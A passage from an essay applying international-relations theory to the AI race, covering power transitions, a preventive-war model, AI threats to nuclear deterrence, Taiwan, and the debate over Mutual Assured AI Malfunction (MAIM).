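However, other powers could tolerate British naval supremacy partly because the Royal Navy could not occupy Prussia or Russia. A state whose AI could disarm a nuclear rival could end that rival's independence without occupying it. Distance also used to offer some protection. The political scientist Robert Gilpin wrote of a "loss-of-strength gradient", meaning that a state's power fades as it operates further from home, but a cyberattack loses very little strength by crossing an ocean. A leading AI state that restricts exports of chips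 and models also withholds the access that made sea powers tolerable.

Walt's theory implies that the better comparison for an AI lead depends on what the lead allows a state to do, and to whom. Japan can treat American AI as something like a friendly merchant fleet, while China has to consider whether it is closer to an army on its border.

### Parity, preponderance and war

Kaufman and colleagues deliberately did not address whether balances keep the peace. Those who think they do usually argue that a state won't attack an equal, because it can't count on winning. But two equal states may each think they can win. When one state is far stronger, the weaker one has good reason to give way, and the stronger one can get what it wants without fighting.

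*The War Ledger* (1980), by A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler, develops power transition theory. In this theory, a dominant state sets the rules of the international order, and the danger comes when a state that dislikes those rules grows strong enough to challenge it. Organski and Kugler thought this growth came mostly from industrialisation at home, so alliances could do little to stop it. They measured power by national output from the 1860s to the 1970s and found that the strongest states fought major wars with one another only when one was overtaking another, and that about half of the overtakings ended in war. The sample contained only a handful of wars, so one more or one fewer would have changed that proportion noticeably.

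Power transition theory also has to explain peaceful cases, such as the United States overtaking Britain without a war. Its proponents answer that the United States was broadly satisfied with the British order. That may be right, but it is hard to judge how satisfied a rising state is without looking at whether it went to war. Other explanations for the danger of parity are that near-equals have the most trouble telling who would win, and that a state that expects to fall behind may attack while it still can.

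Statistics on ordinary pairs of states also favour preponderance, but only mildly. *Dangerous Dyads* (Bremer 1992) compared all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965 and estimated how seven factors were related to the start of a war. When it analysed the factors together, a shared border mattered most, followed by the absence of an alliance, of an advanced economy and of democracy. Pairs in which neither state was far stronger were also more likely to fight, but this factor ranked fifth, ahead only of the presence of a major power.

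Some of these results depend heavily on the method. Theory and earlier evidence had suggested that allies fight each other *more* often, and Bremer's simple comparisons generally supported such expectations. The relationship reversed when he accounted for the other factors, perhaps because neighbours are more likely both to ally and to fight. Buhaug (2005), in *Dangerous Dyads Revisited*, repeated the analysis with newer data and allowed for the effect of one year's events between two states on the next. He concluded that democracies may be less peaceful than people had thought.

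The United States and China don't share a border, which is the most reassuring point on Bremer's list of warning signs for war. They do have most of the others: they aren't allies, one of them isn't a democracy, both are major powers, and neither is overwhelmingly more powerful overall.

Bremer counted wars, so a weak state that surrenders a province to avoid a fight is at peace in his data. Preponderance could therefore look safe because it lets the stronger state dominate without fighting. The distribution of power with the fewest wars may not be the one that best prevents both war and domination.

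### Do nuclear weapons make parity safer?

Even the winner of a war between two nuclear-armed states could lose its cities, so parity might be much less dangerous than it was in 1914. In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, Rauchhaus (2009) found that the odds of war "precipitously drop" when both states have nuclear weapons. He also found that war and lesser military disputes were more likely when only one state has them.

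Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, used methods they consider more suitable than those of earlier research and found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to go to war than other pairs. Where only one state had nuclear weapons, they found more low-level conflict but not more war. They note that earlier research implied that nuclear-armed pairs were 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars.

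A number that large is a warning sign. If a group of states has had almost no wars, a standard statistical model can push its estimated risk almost as close to zero as one likes. But a lack of wars may mean very little when wars are rare anyway. Suppose that an ordinary pair of states has a 1 in 2,000 chance of starting a war in any year, and that there have been 500 years of observations of nuclear-armed pairs (ten pairs for fifty years, say). If nuclear weapons made no difference at all, the chance of seeing no wars would still be

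$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2000}\right)^{500} \approx 0.78.$$

The numbers are only illustrative, and bitter rivals have a higher risk than ordinary pairs. But even a pair with a 1% chance of war every year would have a 64% chance of avoiding war for 45 years. The long peace between the United States and the Soviet Union is therefore weaker evidence for nuclear deterrence than it seems. For the same reason, Bell and Miller's failure to find an effect doesn't rule one out.

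Nuclear weapons might also deter nuclear war but increase conventional conflict between the states that have them. Political scientists call this proposition the stability–instability paradox (Goldsmith and Bailo, *No paradox here?*). If both governments are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, each can take more risks in a conventional conflict. India and Pakistan fought over the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both tested nuclear weapons.

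Rauchhaus thought his results supported the paradox, but Bell and Miller found no sign of it. Goldsmith and Bailo estimated how much conflict nuclear-armed states would have had without the weapons and compared this with how much they actually had. Their results were weak and mixed. In a summary for E-International Relations, Goldsmith calls the evidence for the paradox "very flimsy".

These researchers may have been looking at the wrong kind of conflict. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan 2026) added indirect conflicts to the data and found that nuclear-armed pairs of states were significantly more likely to engage in them. Nuclear-armed pairs may also differ too much from one another to be treated as one group. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) compares them by the strength of the incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. In Trager's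 model, a strong incentive makes conventional war much less likely, presumably because any war could turn nuclear.

If Trager is right, AI that threatened nuclear arsenals might reduce the number of small wars while making each one far more dangerous. A balance that kept both arsenals safe would have the opposite effect, and might allow more cyberattacks and proxy wars. That still seems better, since a single nuclear war could do more harm than many small ones.

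The room for smaller conflicts may not last. The political scientist Michael Cohen thinks the stability-instability paradox explains the conflict between India and Pakistan, but that it doesn't lead states to keep challenging each other in the long run. He suggests that Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, may have become more moderate after the ten-month crisis with India that ended in 2002. This is a hopeful idea, but leaders can learn caution this way only if they survive the crisis.

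### Why the number of states matters

All of these statistics compare states two at a time, but a third state can change the result. Niou and Ordeshook (1986), in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, modelled leaders who want more resources but put their country's survival first. Suppose three states have resources of 40, 35 and 25, and the larger total always wins. Any two can defeat the third, since even the two smallest have 60 between them. But if the two largest conquered the third and divided its resources, one would have more than half the total and could conquer the other, unless they ended up exactly equal. The state that expects to end up smaller therefore has a selfish reason to protect the third.

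Now suppose the resources are 55, 25 and 20. The two smaller states have only 45 together, so no alliance can save them. In general, if the shares are $r_1 \ge r_2 \ge \dots \ge r_n$, the others can hold off the strongest state only if

$$r_1 \le r_2 + r_3 + \dots + r_n,$$

which means that it has no more than half of the total.

A balance of this kind doesn't guarantee that weaker states keep what they have. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose, in *The Balance of Power* (1989), distinguish system stability, in which no state faces the loss of its sovereignty, from resource stability, in which shares change only because economies grow at different rates. In the first example, the state with 25 could respond to a joint attack by offering 10 to the state with 40, leaving the three with 50, 35 and 15. The strongest state would gain without fighting, and the other two could still match it together and would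 have every reason to stop it from gaining more. The weakest state would survive but lose two-fifths of its resources.

By the same arithmetic, a state with 51% of the power beats a single rival with 49%. Yet Waltz thought two great powers were safer than several. In *Bipolarity and War*, Wayman found that between 1816 and 1965, wars were smaller when two states held most of the power, but war was more likely when alliances had hardened into two blocs. His evidence is correlational and comes mostly from before the nuclear age, but it gives some reason to prefer a world in which countries other than the United States and China don't all have to pick a side in AI.

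The model's arithmetic is hard to apply to AI because power isn't a single quantity. If chips were the only resource, the United States would already have more power than all other states combined and there would be no balance, but China still has its nuclear deterrent. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, an article on systems with three great powers, treats land forces as the ultimate form of military power, and wealth and population as latent power. Commercial data centres are also latent power, and how much they matter depends on how quickly a government can turn them to military use.

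Adding up allies' AI resources is misleading too. Allies can pool money and chips, but two countries whose best models are each seven months behind the leader's don't have an up-to-date model between them. A coalition of trailing countries would have to combine its resources in a joint project early enough to catch up.

### Which findings depend on slow, visible change?

The obstacles to forming a coalition don't depend on change being slow, and they probably apply to AI at least as strongly. A government can hope that others will do the work of offsetting the leader, and it can also doubt that superintelligence is coming. Domestic resistance to reform could also hinder states, although copying a published model is much easier than copying another state's army or tax system.

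The European great powers generally didn't act against a state whose lead was still small. They could wait because a state needed years to raise armies and conquer its neighbours, and others could watch it happen. Naval and missile treaties likewise covered ships and silos that people could count. An AI company, however, can keep its strongest model unreleased. In a fast intelligence explosion, a leader might go from slightly ahead to dominant in less time than its rivals would need to negotiate an alliance, so they would have to act while its lead was still small.

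Power transitions would also be much faster. A challenger that starts with half the leader's power and gains 5% a year on it needs about 14 years to catch up. If power instead depends on a quantity that doubles every four months for the challenger and every six for the leader, the same challenger catches up in one year, because it doubles three times while the leader doubles twice. Organski and Kugler's evidence comes from industrial growth over decades, so it can't show whether such a short transition would be safer. The two states would spend less time dangerously close in power, but they would also have less time to notice the change and adjust to it.

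Two limits on past empires may be weaker in a world with advanced AI. The first is the arrival of new powers from outside, which helped save Europe from domination. Competition in AI is already global, so no outside power is left to enter it. The second is the difficulty of governing. Kaufman and colleagues observe that empires grew larger and more stable when rulers found better ways to administer territory and send messages, and that domination becomes easier when a conqueror can turn its conquests into more power. AI that could supervise officials and monitor a population might help a conqueror both govern territory and gain power from it.

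The closest historical case to a sudden leap is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949. The United States did not use its monopoly to conquer the Soviet Union, and it did not attack to stop the Soviets from building their own bomb. But it had few bombs at first and faced a very large Soviet army, so its monopoly was far from a decisive strategic advantage.

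## When would a shift in AI power give a state reason to attack?

War destroys wealth and lives, so two states that could foresee its result should prefer a settlement that reflects that result without the fighting. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight anyway, and one of his answers was the commitment problem. A state that is gaining power can offer its rival good terms today, but it can't credibly promise not to use its later strength to demand more, because no authority above states would enforce the promise. The rival may then prefer to fight while it still has a fair chance of winning. Robert Powell argued in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) that several explanations of war share this mechanism, and that large, rapid shifts in power trigger it.

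### A simple model of preventive attack

A preventive attack is one a state makes now because it expects to be weaker later. Suppose two states dispute a prize, such as a territory, that yields 1 unit of value every period. Each state values a unit next period at only $d$ of a unit now, so holding the prize forever is worth $1/(1-d)$. If they fight, the winner keeps the prize forever. The declining state would win with probability $p_1$ now and $p_2$ after the shift. A war reduces the declining state's payoff by $c_D$ and the rising state's by $c_R$.

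By attacking now, the declining state can expect

$$\frac{p_1}{1-d} - c_D.$$

To see whether peace could be better, take the most generous peace possible. In the current period the rising state lets the declining state have the whole yield of 1. After the shift, the rising state will concede only what it must to avoid a war. It could get $(1-p_2)/(1-d) - c_R$ by fighting, so the declining state can keep at most $p_2/(1-d) + c_R$. Peace is therefore worth at most

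$$1 + d\left(\frac{p_2}{1-d} + c_R\right).$$

The declining state attacks if fighting is worth more than even this peace. After multiplying both expressions by $1-d$ and rearranging, the condition is

$$p_1 - d\,p_2 > (1-d)(1 + c_D + d\,c_R).$$

The left side grows as the declining state's chances in a later war get worse, and the right side grows with the cost of war to either state. The rising state's cost matters because the more it would lose in a later war, the more it will concede to avoid one.

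With $d = 0.9$ the prize is worth 10 in total, and the condition gives these results:

| Chance of winning now | Chance after the shift | Cost of war to each state | Left side | Right side | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.29 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.29 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.29 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.29 | Yes |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.05 | No |

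In the first row, fighting is worth 4 to the declining state, and the best peace is worth only 2.8. In the second row, peace could be worth 4.6, so the state has no reason to attack. When war costs each state 5, half the value of the prize, no shift leads to war, not even a fall from certain victory to certain defeat.

A state's reason to attack depends on how its power is changing, not on whether the two sides are equal. A state with a stable 90% chance of winning can live in peace with a much weaker rival, but one whose chance is falling from 90% to 50% attacks, even though the shift ends in parity. A leading state whose rival is catching up quickly may therefore have as much reason to attack as a trailing state that is falling further behind. People who want a balance among AI states should care how quickly it arrives.

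Spreading the shift over time can remove the declining state's reason to attack. If the fall from 0.5 to 0.1 happens in four equal steps, the rising state can give up the whole yield for four periods while it grows. The declining state can then get about 4.75 from peace, more than the 4 it would get by fighting. It ends up as weak as in the first row but receives more while it declines.

An intelligence explosion would be close to the opposite extreme, because it might leave no time for such payments. As the periods become very short, the condition approaches

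$$p_1 - p_2 > k_D + k_R,$$

where $k_D$ and $k_R$ are the costs of war as shares of the prize's total value. If war costs each state a tenth of the prize, any sudden fall of more than 20 percentage points is enough.

In this simplified model, both states know the odds in advance and one war ends the dispute for good, whereas a real country can rebuild bombed data centres. Under more realistic assumptions, fast shifts should still be more dangerous than slow ones, and even a huge shift should still be safe if war would be destructive enough.

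In the AI race, either of the two leading states could be the declining one. Katzke and Futerman argue that a bid for superintelligence carries a significant risk of war unless rivals don't understand its importance, don't know about it, or think they can still win the race. They think so large a project probably can't be kept secret. The last exception is an argument for keeping the race close, since a government that expects to win has little reason to start a war over it. However, only one government can be right about that, and the other may realise its mistake very late.

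### Misjudged strength

States can also go to war because they disagree about who would win. If the prize is again worth 10 and a war would do damage worth 1 to each side, a government that thinks it has a 65% chance of winning will refuse any settlement worth less than 5.5. If both governments are that confident, they need 11 between them, but there are only 10 to share. If the war would do damage worth 5 to each side, both would accept 1.5, so they could still settle despite their overconfidence.

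The two governments could in principle correct their estimates by sharing information. Fearon argues that they often can't because each knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and each has reasons to bluff.

AI could make this worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) observes that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computers. Estimates of the American lead conflicted this autumn even for models that anyone could test. Unreleased models and military systems are much harder to judge.

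A state can also lose an AI advantage by demonstrating it. If the United States proved to China that it could enter a Chinese military network, China would fix the vulnerability. A missile test doesn't have this problem, because the other side can watch it and still be unable to stop the missile.

Fearon also sees a reason for states not to attack, which he gives in a chapter on AI for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. If both sides may have hacked each other, he argues, neither can be sure that a complicated military operation will work, and this could be "a mild force for peace". It would be less reassuring if one side were sure it was the better hacker.

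Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the most dangerous time is the ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people. She therefore suggests that a faster, more transparent race might be safer. Transparency would reduce misjudgement, but speed probably would not help, because racing governments have strong reasons to hide their progress and a fast shift makes the commitment problem worse.

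### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

The commitment problem and misjudged strength are both less likely to lead to war when fighting would bring heavy losses. A war between the United States and China would bring such losses mainly because each can answer a nuclear attack with one of its own. If AI took that ability away from one of them, the other could fight with much smaller losses.

Hendrycks and colleagues worry about a strategic monopoly, in which one state's AI exposes an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers or stops its missiles. Pimpale (2026) likewise thinks that a large AI lead could weaken mutual deterrence (*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*). A successful first strike on an enemy's nuclear forces could start and end a great-power war within hours, leaving the victim at the attacker's mercy.

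Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, are more doubtful. They wrote about the question in *Foreign Affairs* and discussed it system by system in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, the area to search covers tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine faint evidence from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellites that look for wakes. But the attacker would need a huge number of underwater sensors, and the defender could jam them or play recordings of submarines as decoys. An attacker that missed even one submarine could face as many as 200 warheads.

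Temporary windows of vulnerability are still possible, though. At times between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines rather well, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Winter-Levy thinks this never came close to allowing a complete first strike. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that, if missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, countries could put them in large lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

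Mobile launchers, the large trucks that carry some of Russia's and China's missiles, look more exposed. The United States probably already has more satellite images and other intelligence on them than its analysts can study, and AI is good at searching through such material. By narrowing down where a launcher might be, AI would also reduce the number of warheads an attacker needs to destroy it. But the countermeasures are cheap and don't require advanced AI. The defender can hang netting over roads, build dummy trucks and move the real ones at night or under cloud.

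Missile defence might have to detect, track and destroy hundreds of missiles in under 30 minutes. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. AI might help tell warheads from decoys, but decoys are often much cheaper than interceptors. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop other ways of delivering nuclear weapons. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, and Fearon points out that people who can smuggle huge quantities of drugs into a country could perhaps smuggle in small nuclear bombs.

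A cyberattack on the networks through which leaders give nuclear orders is the hardest threat to assess. Winter-Levy thinks this is where AI could most plausibly make a difference. The attack might only delay retaliation, but that could give the attacker time to find submarines and launchers. Nuclear powers protect these networks with backups and separate software, and keep some parts free of digital technology. Some have also prepared for losing them. British submarines carry a sealed letter that may contain the prime minister's instructions to retaliate, and the Soviet Union designed a system called Dead Hand to retaliate automatically if its leadership was destroyed.

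Fearon's chapter is most persuasive on the difficulty of doing all this at once. A disarming strike has to work against every kind of weapon on the first attempt, and nobody can rehearse it. Suppose an attacker must destroy 200 targets and has an independent 99% chance with each. The chance of destroying them all is

$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13.$$

Even with a 99.9% chance of destroying each target, the attacker would miss at least one in almost a fifth of attempts. Real failures would often share a cause, such as a decoy that fools every sensor. This makes complete success somewhat more likely than these figures imply, but it also means that many weapons may survive a failed strike.

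AI may also help the side that is hiding. RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that AI could preserve deterrence by making military deception more effective. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts his view with that of Hendrycks and colleagues.

These replies assume that the defender has time to respond. Winter-Levy argues that windows of vulnerability open if AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. Rivals would notice a new missile shield or sensors spreading across the ocean, but they might not notice a sudden improvement in how well a state analyses data it already collects. The attacker would need time too, because its armed forces would have to test and adopt the new ability.

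Superintelligence could also find methods that nobody has thought of. Rendall and colleagues compare people who speculate about this to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon objects that we can't discuss policy sensibly if we let ourselves imagine any ability that physics allows. He is right that planners need some limits, but a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to imagine. His case is strong for abilities that develop over years, but there is little evidence either way about a leap within a few months.

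An attacker might also settle for less than complete success. According to Winter-Levy, most academic specialists think that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would be of little use, because the remaining 10% could still devastate the United States. But American policymakers have long pursued "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. AI that improves a first strike without perfecting it could therefore reduce the expected losses from a war enough to tempt some leaders to attack.

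The effort to keep deterrents safe is itself dangerous. A government that fears for its command network might let lower-ranking officers launch weapons or drive its mobile launchers faster, and both increase the risk of an accident. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

Fearon also questions whether the balance of power still matters much among nuclear states. Before nuclear weapons, a state's safety from invasion depended on how its army and economy compared with its rivals'. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction won by the side willing to run the higher risk of nuclear war. If he is right, neither the United States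 nor China should panic about coming second in AI, though either government might panic anyway. His argument is less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons.

### Would leaders attack?

A state that fears losing its nuclear deterrent in the future still faces its rival's deterrent today. Suppose the prize is worth 10 in total, the declining state has an even chance of winning it, and a full war would do that state 5 worth of damage. The expected value of attacking is then zero, while one more period of peace could bring the state the prize's yield of 1. So the prospect of becoming helpless later doesn't by itself make full-scale war attractive. However, the damage is measured relative to the prize, so the same war would count as a smaller loss if the alternative were the end of the country's independence.

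A limited attack could be more tempting. If the declining state expects to lose only 1 from a strike on data centres, and the strike has an even chance of stopping the shift, attacking is worth 4 again. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a threatened government might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, hoping the war would stay limited. They add that having a non-nuclear option might make an attack more likely, because the attacker would see less risk of full nuclear retaliation. The greatest danger is that the attacker would underestimate that risk.

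*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper, sets out a framework of variables that affect the risk of such an attack. It considers wars to secure the advantages of AGI as well as wars to deny them to a rival. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark discussed the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025). He summarised the answer to whether the race makes war more likely as yes, "if people believe in powerful AI". He saw an awkward choice for people who advise governments, because leaders who understand how much AI could change may prepare for it better but may also be readier to attack.

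Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, also stresses that stability depends on what leaders think AI can do, whether or not they are right. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) provides a little evidence of how such beliefs affect people's advice. It reports on RAND exercises about a hypothetical AGI, in which participants did not have to live with the consequences of their advice. Those who thought that AGI would give its first developer an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would have to bypass the US government's usual procedures.

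Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to expect restraint. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not eliminate a rival's AI programme. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. The record of preventive strikes partly supports this last point. Israel bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

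Some of these reasons could weaken. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests at least one leader no longer sees AI as science fiction. They think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Data centres have also become military targets. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, though neither country has nuclear weapons.

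According to the summary of RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about the size and timing of the danger could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but it could also discourage leaders from taking great risks. Winter-Levy adds that leaders know what a nuclear war would look like but not what losing the AI race would look like. A government that can safely wait will usually learn more by doing so, but it loses that option if it thinks the decisive leap is only weeks away.

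The target can also make an attack less attractive. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, however fast the race moves. In the model, resilience lowers $p_1$, because a strike that only interrupts a project for a few weeks is unlikely to prevent the shift. Governments can also threaten sabotage short of war, though a rival might not distinguish it from war.

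A planned attack in peacetime seems unlikely. An attack is easier to imagine if the two states are already in a crisis and one of them thinks time is running out.

### Taiwan

Such a crisis could arise over Taiwan. China claims the island, whose factories make a large share of the world's most advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to worsen existing tensions and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

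An attack on Taiwan, or a blockade, could slow American AI without a strike on American territory. Suppose the computing power available to American companies would otherwise double every nine months. If all new supply stopped for 18 months, they would have a quarter of the computing power they would have had without the interruption. China would lose less in absolute terms, because it buys fewer of these chips and American export controls already keep the best ones from it. Taiwan's chip industry therefore protects the island less than it would if China depended on that industry as much as the United States does.

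Attacking Taiwan would not give China the lead in AI. The United States would keep its much larger stock of chips, and China could close the gap only with chips from its own factories. Capturing Taiwan's factories might not help much, since they depend on foreign machines and skilled staff and might not survive the fighting. The attack would also put China's trade at risk. It looks like a poor way to win the AI race, although a government that only wanted to stop its rival from pulling away might judge it differently.

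Nuclear deterrence also protects Taiwan less than it protects the United States or China. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, so its safety depends partly on whether the United States would risk nuclear war for it. In Fearon's auction, the side that cares more has an advantage, and China may care more about Taiwan than the United States does.

AI could help either the attacker or the defender in the fighting itself. Fearon notes that Chinese missiles already threaten American forces in the western Pacific, and that better targeting could help China disable them at the start of an invasion of Taiwan. He guesses that once both sides have such AI, it will favour the defender, because attackers have to expose themselves as they advance. An invasion fleet crossing the strait would be very exposed. The danger would come while China had the better targeting and Taiwan and the United States had not yet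 adapted.

China would have less to gain from cutting off Taiwan's chip exports once the factories that Hendrycks and colleagues want elsewhere are running. But while those factories are being built, Chinese leaders who see Taiwan as their main means of slowing American AI would know that it was becoming less useful for that purpose. This is also a commitment problem, though a fairly mild one, since factories take years to build. A balance in AI wouldn't settle China's claim to Taiwan, which is much older than the AI race, but it could remove one reason to act before a particular date.

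## Can threats of sabotage stop one state from breaking away?

A government that fears a rival's AI project can damage it, or threaten to, instead of waiting or going to war. Hendrycks and colleagues hope this threat will sustain a stalemate, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If each leading state expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, none has much reason to attempt one.

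### What would trigger sabotage?

A state bids for dominance when it tries to open a lead so large that other states could no longer resist it. Having the best models would not count, since some state will always be a little ahead. The main example of a bid is an intelligence recursion. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), which defends MAIM against its critics, distinguishes this from research in which AI only assists people. Rivals would have reason to intervene whether or not the state kept control of the resulting AI, and if it lost control, even its allies would be in danger.

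The possible responses form an escalation ladder, running from mild to severe. A government would begin by spying. It could then secretly degrade a training run, openly attack a data centre's computers, or strike the building itself. Beyond that, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. As David Abecassis explains in *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), starting with mild steps gives the target a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether harsher ones are necessary.

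Defenders of MAIM suggest several ways to keep such a conflict limited. Governments would tell one another what they consider intolerable and how they would respond. They would open their data centres to inspection and build them far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They would also avoid fortifying their projects heavily, because MAIM works only while the projects remain vulnerable.

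Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM partly as a fact and partly as a policy. In their paper's abstract, they say MAIM already describes the AI superpowers' position, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. In their TIME opinion piece, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they write more cautiously that states "may soon enter" such a situation. They also advise the United States to warn that a rival's destabilising project will provoke retaliation, and to expand its capacity for cyberattacks.

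There is little evidence that MAIM already exists. MIRI asks why, apart from export controls, nobody seems to be threatening or sabotaging AI projects to stop their progress. Mazarr finds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to expect a sudden strategic defeat. Secret sabotage might leave no public trace, but a threat can deter only a government that knows about it.

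Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, estimates how likely the MAIM dynamic is to slow AI development by at least six months. For simplicity he assumes that the United States leads and China is the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China will sabotage American AI enough to delay it by six months, and if it does, a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Together these give

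$$0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \approx 0.25.$$

These probabilities are personal judgements, and the result depends heavily on them. An 80% chance at each step would give 51% overall, while a 50% chance would give about 13%. A commenter on the essay put the chance at about 60% for milder forms of sabotage but only 17% for extreme ones. People who disagree about whether MAIM will happen may therefore have different levels of sabotage in mind.

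### How does MAIM compare with nuclear deterrence?

The name imitates mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because the victim would destroy the attacker in return.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | The rival's cities and society | The rival's AI project, at least at first |
| When it acts | After an attack | Before the rival's project succeeds |
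| What triggers it | A nuclear attack, which is hard to miss | A gradual change inside data centres |
| Can the victim recover? | Not from a full-scale attack | Often, after a delay |

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable. They think MAIM clearly lacks four of them: an obvious red line, a visible violation, a known culprit, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three: whether a state's ability to respond would survive an attack, whether the response would work, and whether people would keep control of the technology.

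Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard because MAIM relies on prevention rather than retaliation, which they compare to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that a saboteur doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike, and that the target doesn't even need to know who attacked it. They are right about the weapons, but their point about attribution is hard to reconcile with their claim that a rival can learn from early sabotage that it has crossed a line. If a training run fails and the engineers blame a software fault, their government learns nothing about what China will tolerate.

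Mazarr sees a deeper difference in that MAD helped keep the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the normal response. A nuclear power that receives an ambiguous warning can wait if its submarines will still be able to retaliate tomorrow, but a government that waits under MAIM may lose its only chance to act.

### Could a rival tell when to act?

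AI development may never cross a clear line that would trigger sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney worry about "salami slicing", in which a state approaches superintelligence in steps too small for any one of them to justify an attack. MIRI adds that general models improve at many tasks at once, so a company that wants a better programming assistant may also end up with a better AI researcher. Even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can improve a model considerably after its initial training.

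A simple calculation supports both sides of this argument. Suppose AI does a share $a$ of a laboratory's work almost instantly, while people do the rest at their usual speed. Research then goes

$$\frac{1}{1-a}$$

times as fast. With half the work automated, it goes twice as fast, with 90% ten times, and with 99% a hundred times. In practice, a shortage of chips or slow experiments could hold it back. Still, full automation could be very different from assistance, as Hendrycks and Khoja say. But most of the acceleration comes from the last few percentage points, and a foreign intelligence agency would struggle to tell 90% from 99%.

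Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can deter without specifying exactly what would trigger it. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia doesn't know exactly what would get a plane shot down, but the possibility probably makes it more careful.

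States can easily avoid the acts in these examples, such as shutting down another country's power grid. But AI companies automate their own research as part of ordinary business, and Hendrycks and Khoja write that most of the leading ones are planning for a recursion. A company could therefore cross the line before its government had decided to try to break away.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which other states can observe more easily. But this would also delay useful AI, and the threat might be less credible, since a government would find it harder to justify an attack over a shipment of chips than over an imminent superintelligence.

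Even a clear line would be of little use if rivals couldn't tell when a state had crossed it, which is one objection Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. As Mazarr restates it, intelligence about a rival's AI is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could hide its data centres or spread its training across many sites.

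Defenders of MAIM reply that frontier data centres are very large and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. Intelligence agencies also routinely spy on rivals' technology. But a satellite image of a data centre doesn't show whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. To learn that, a rival would need a spy in the company, access to its computers or permission to inspect.

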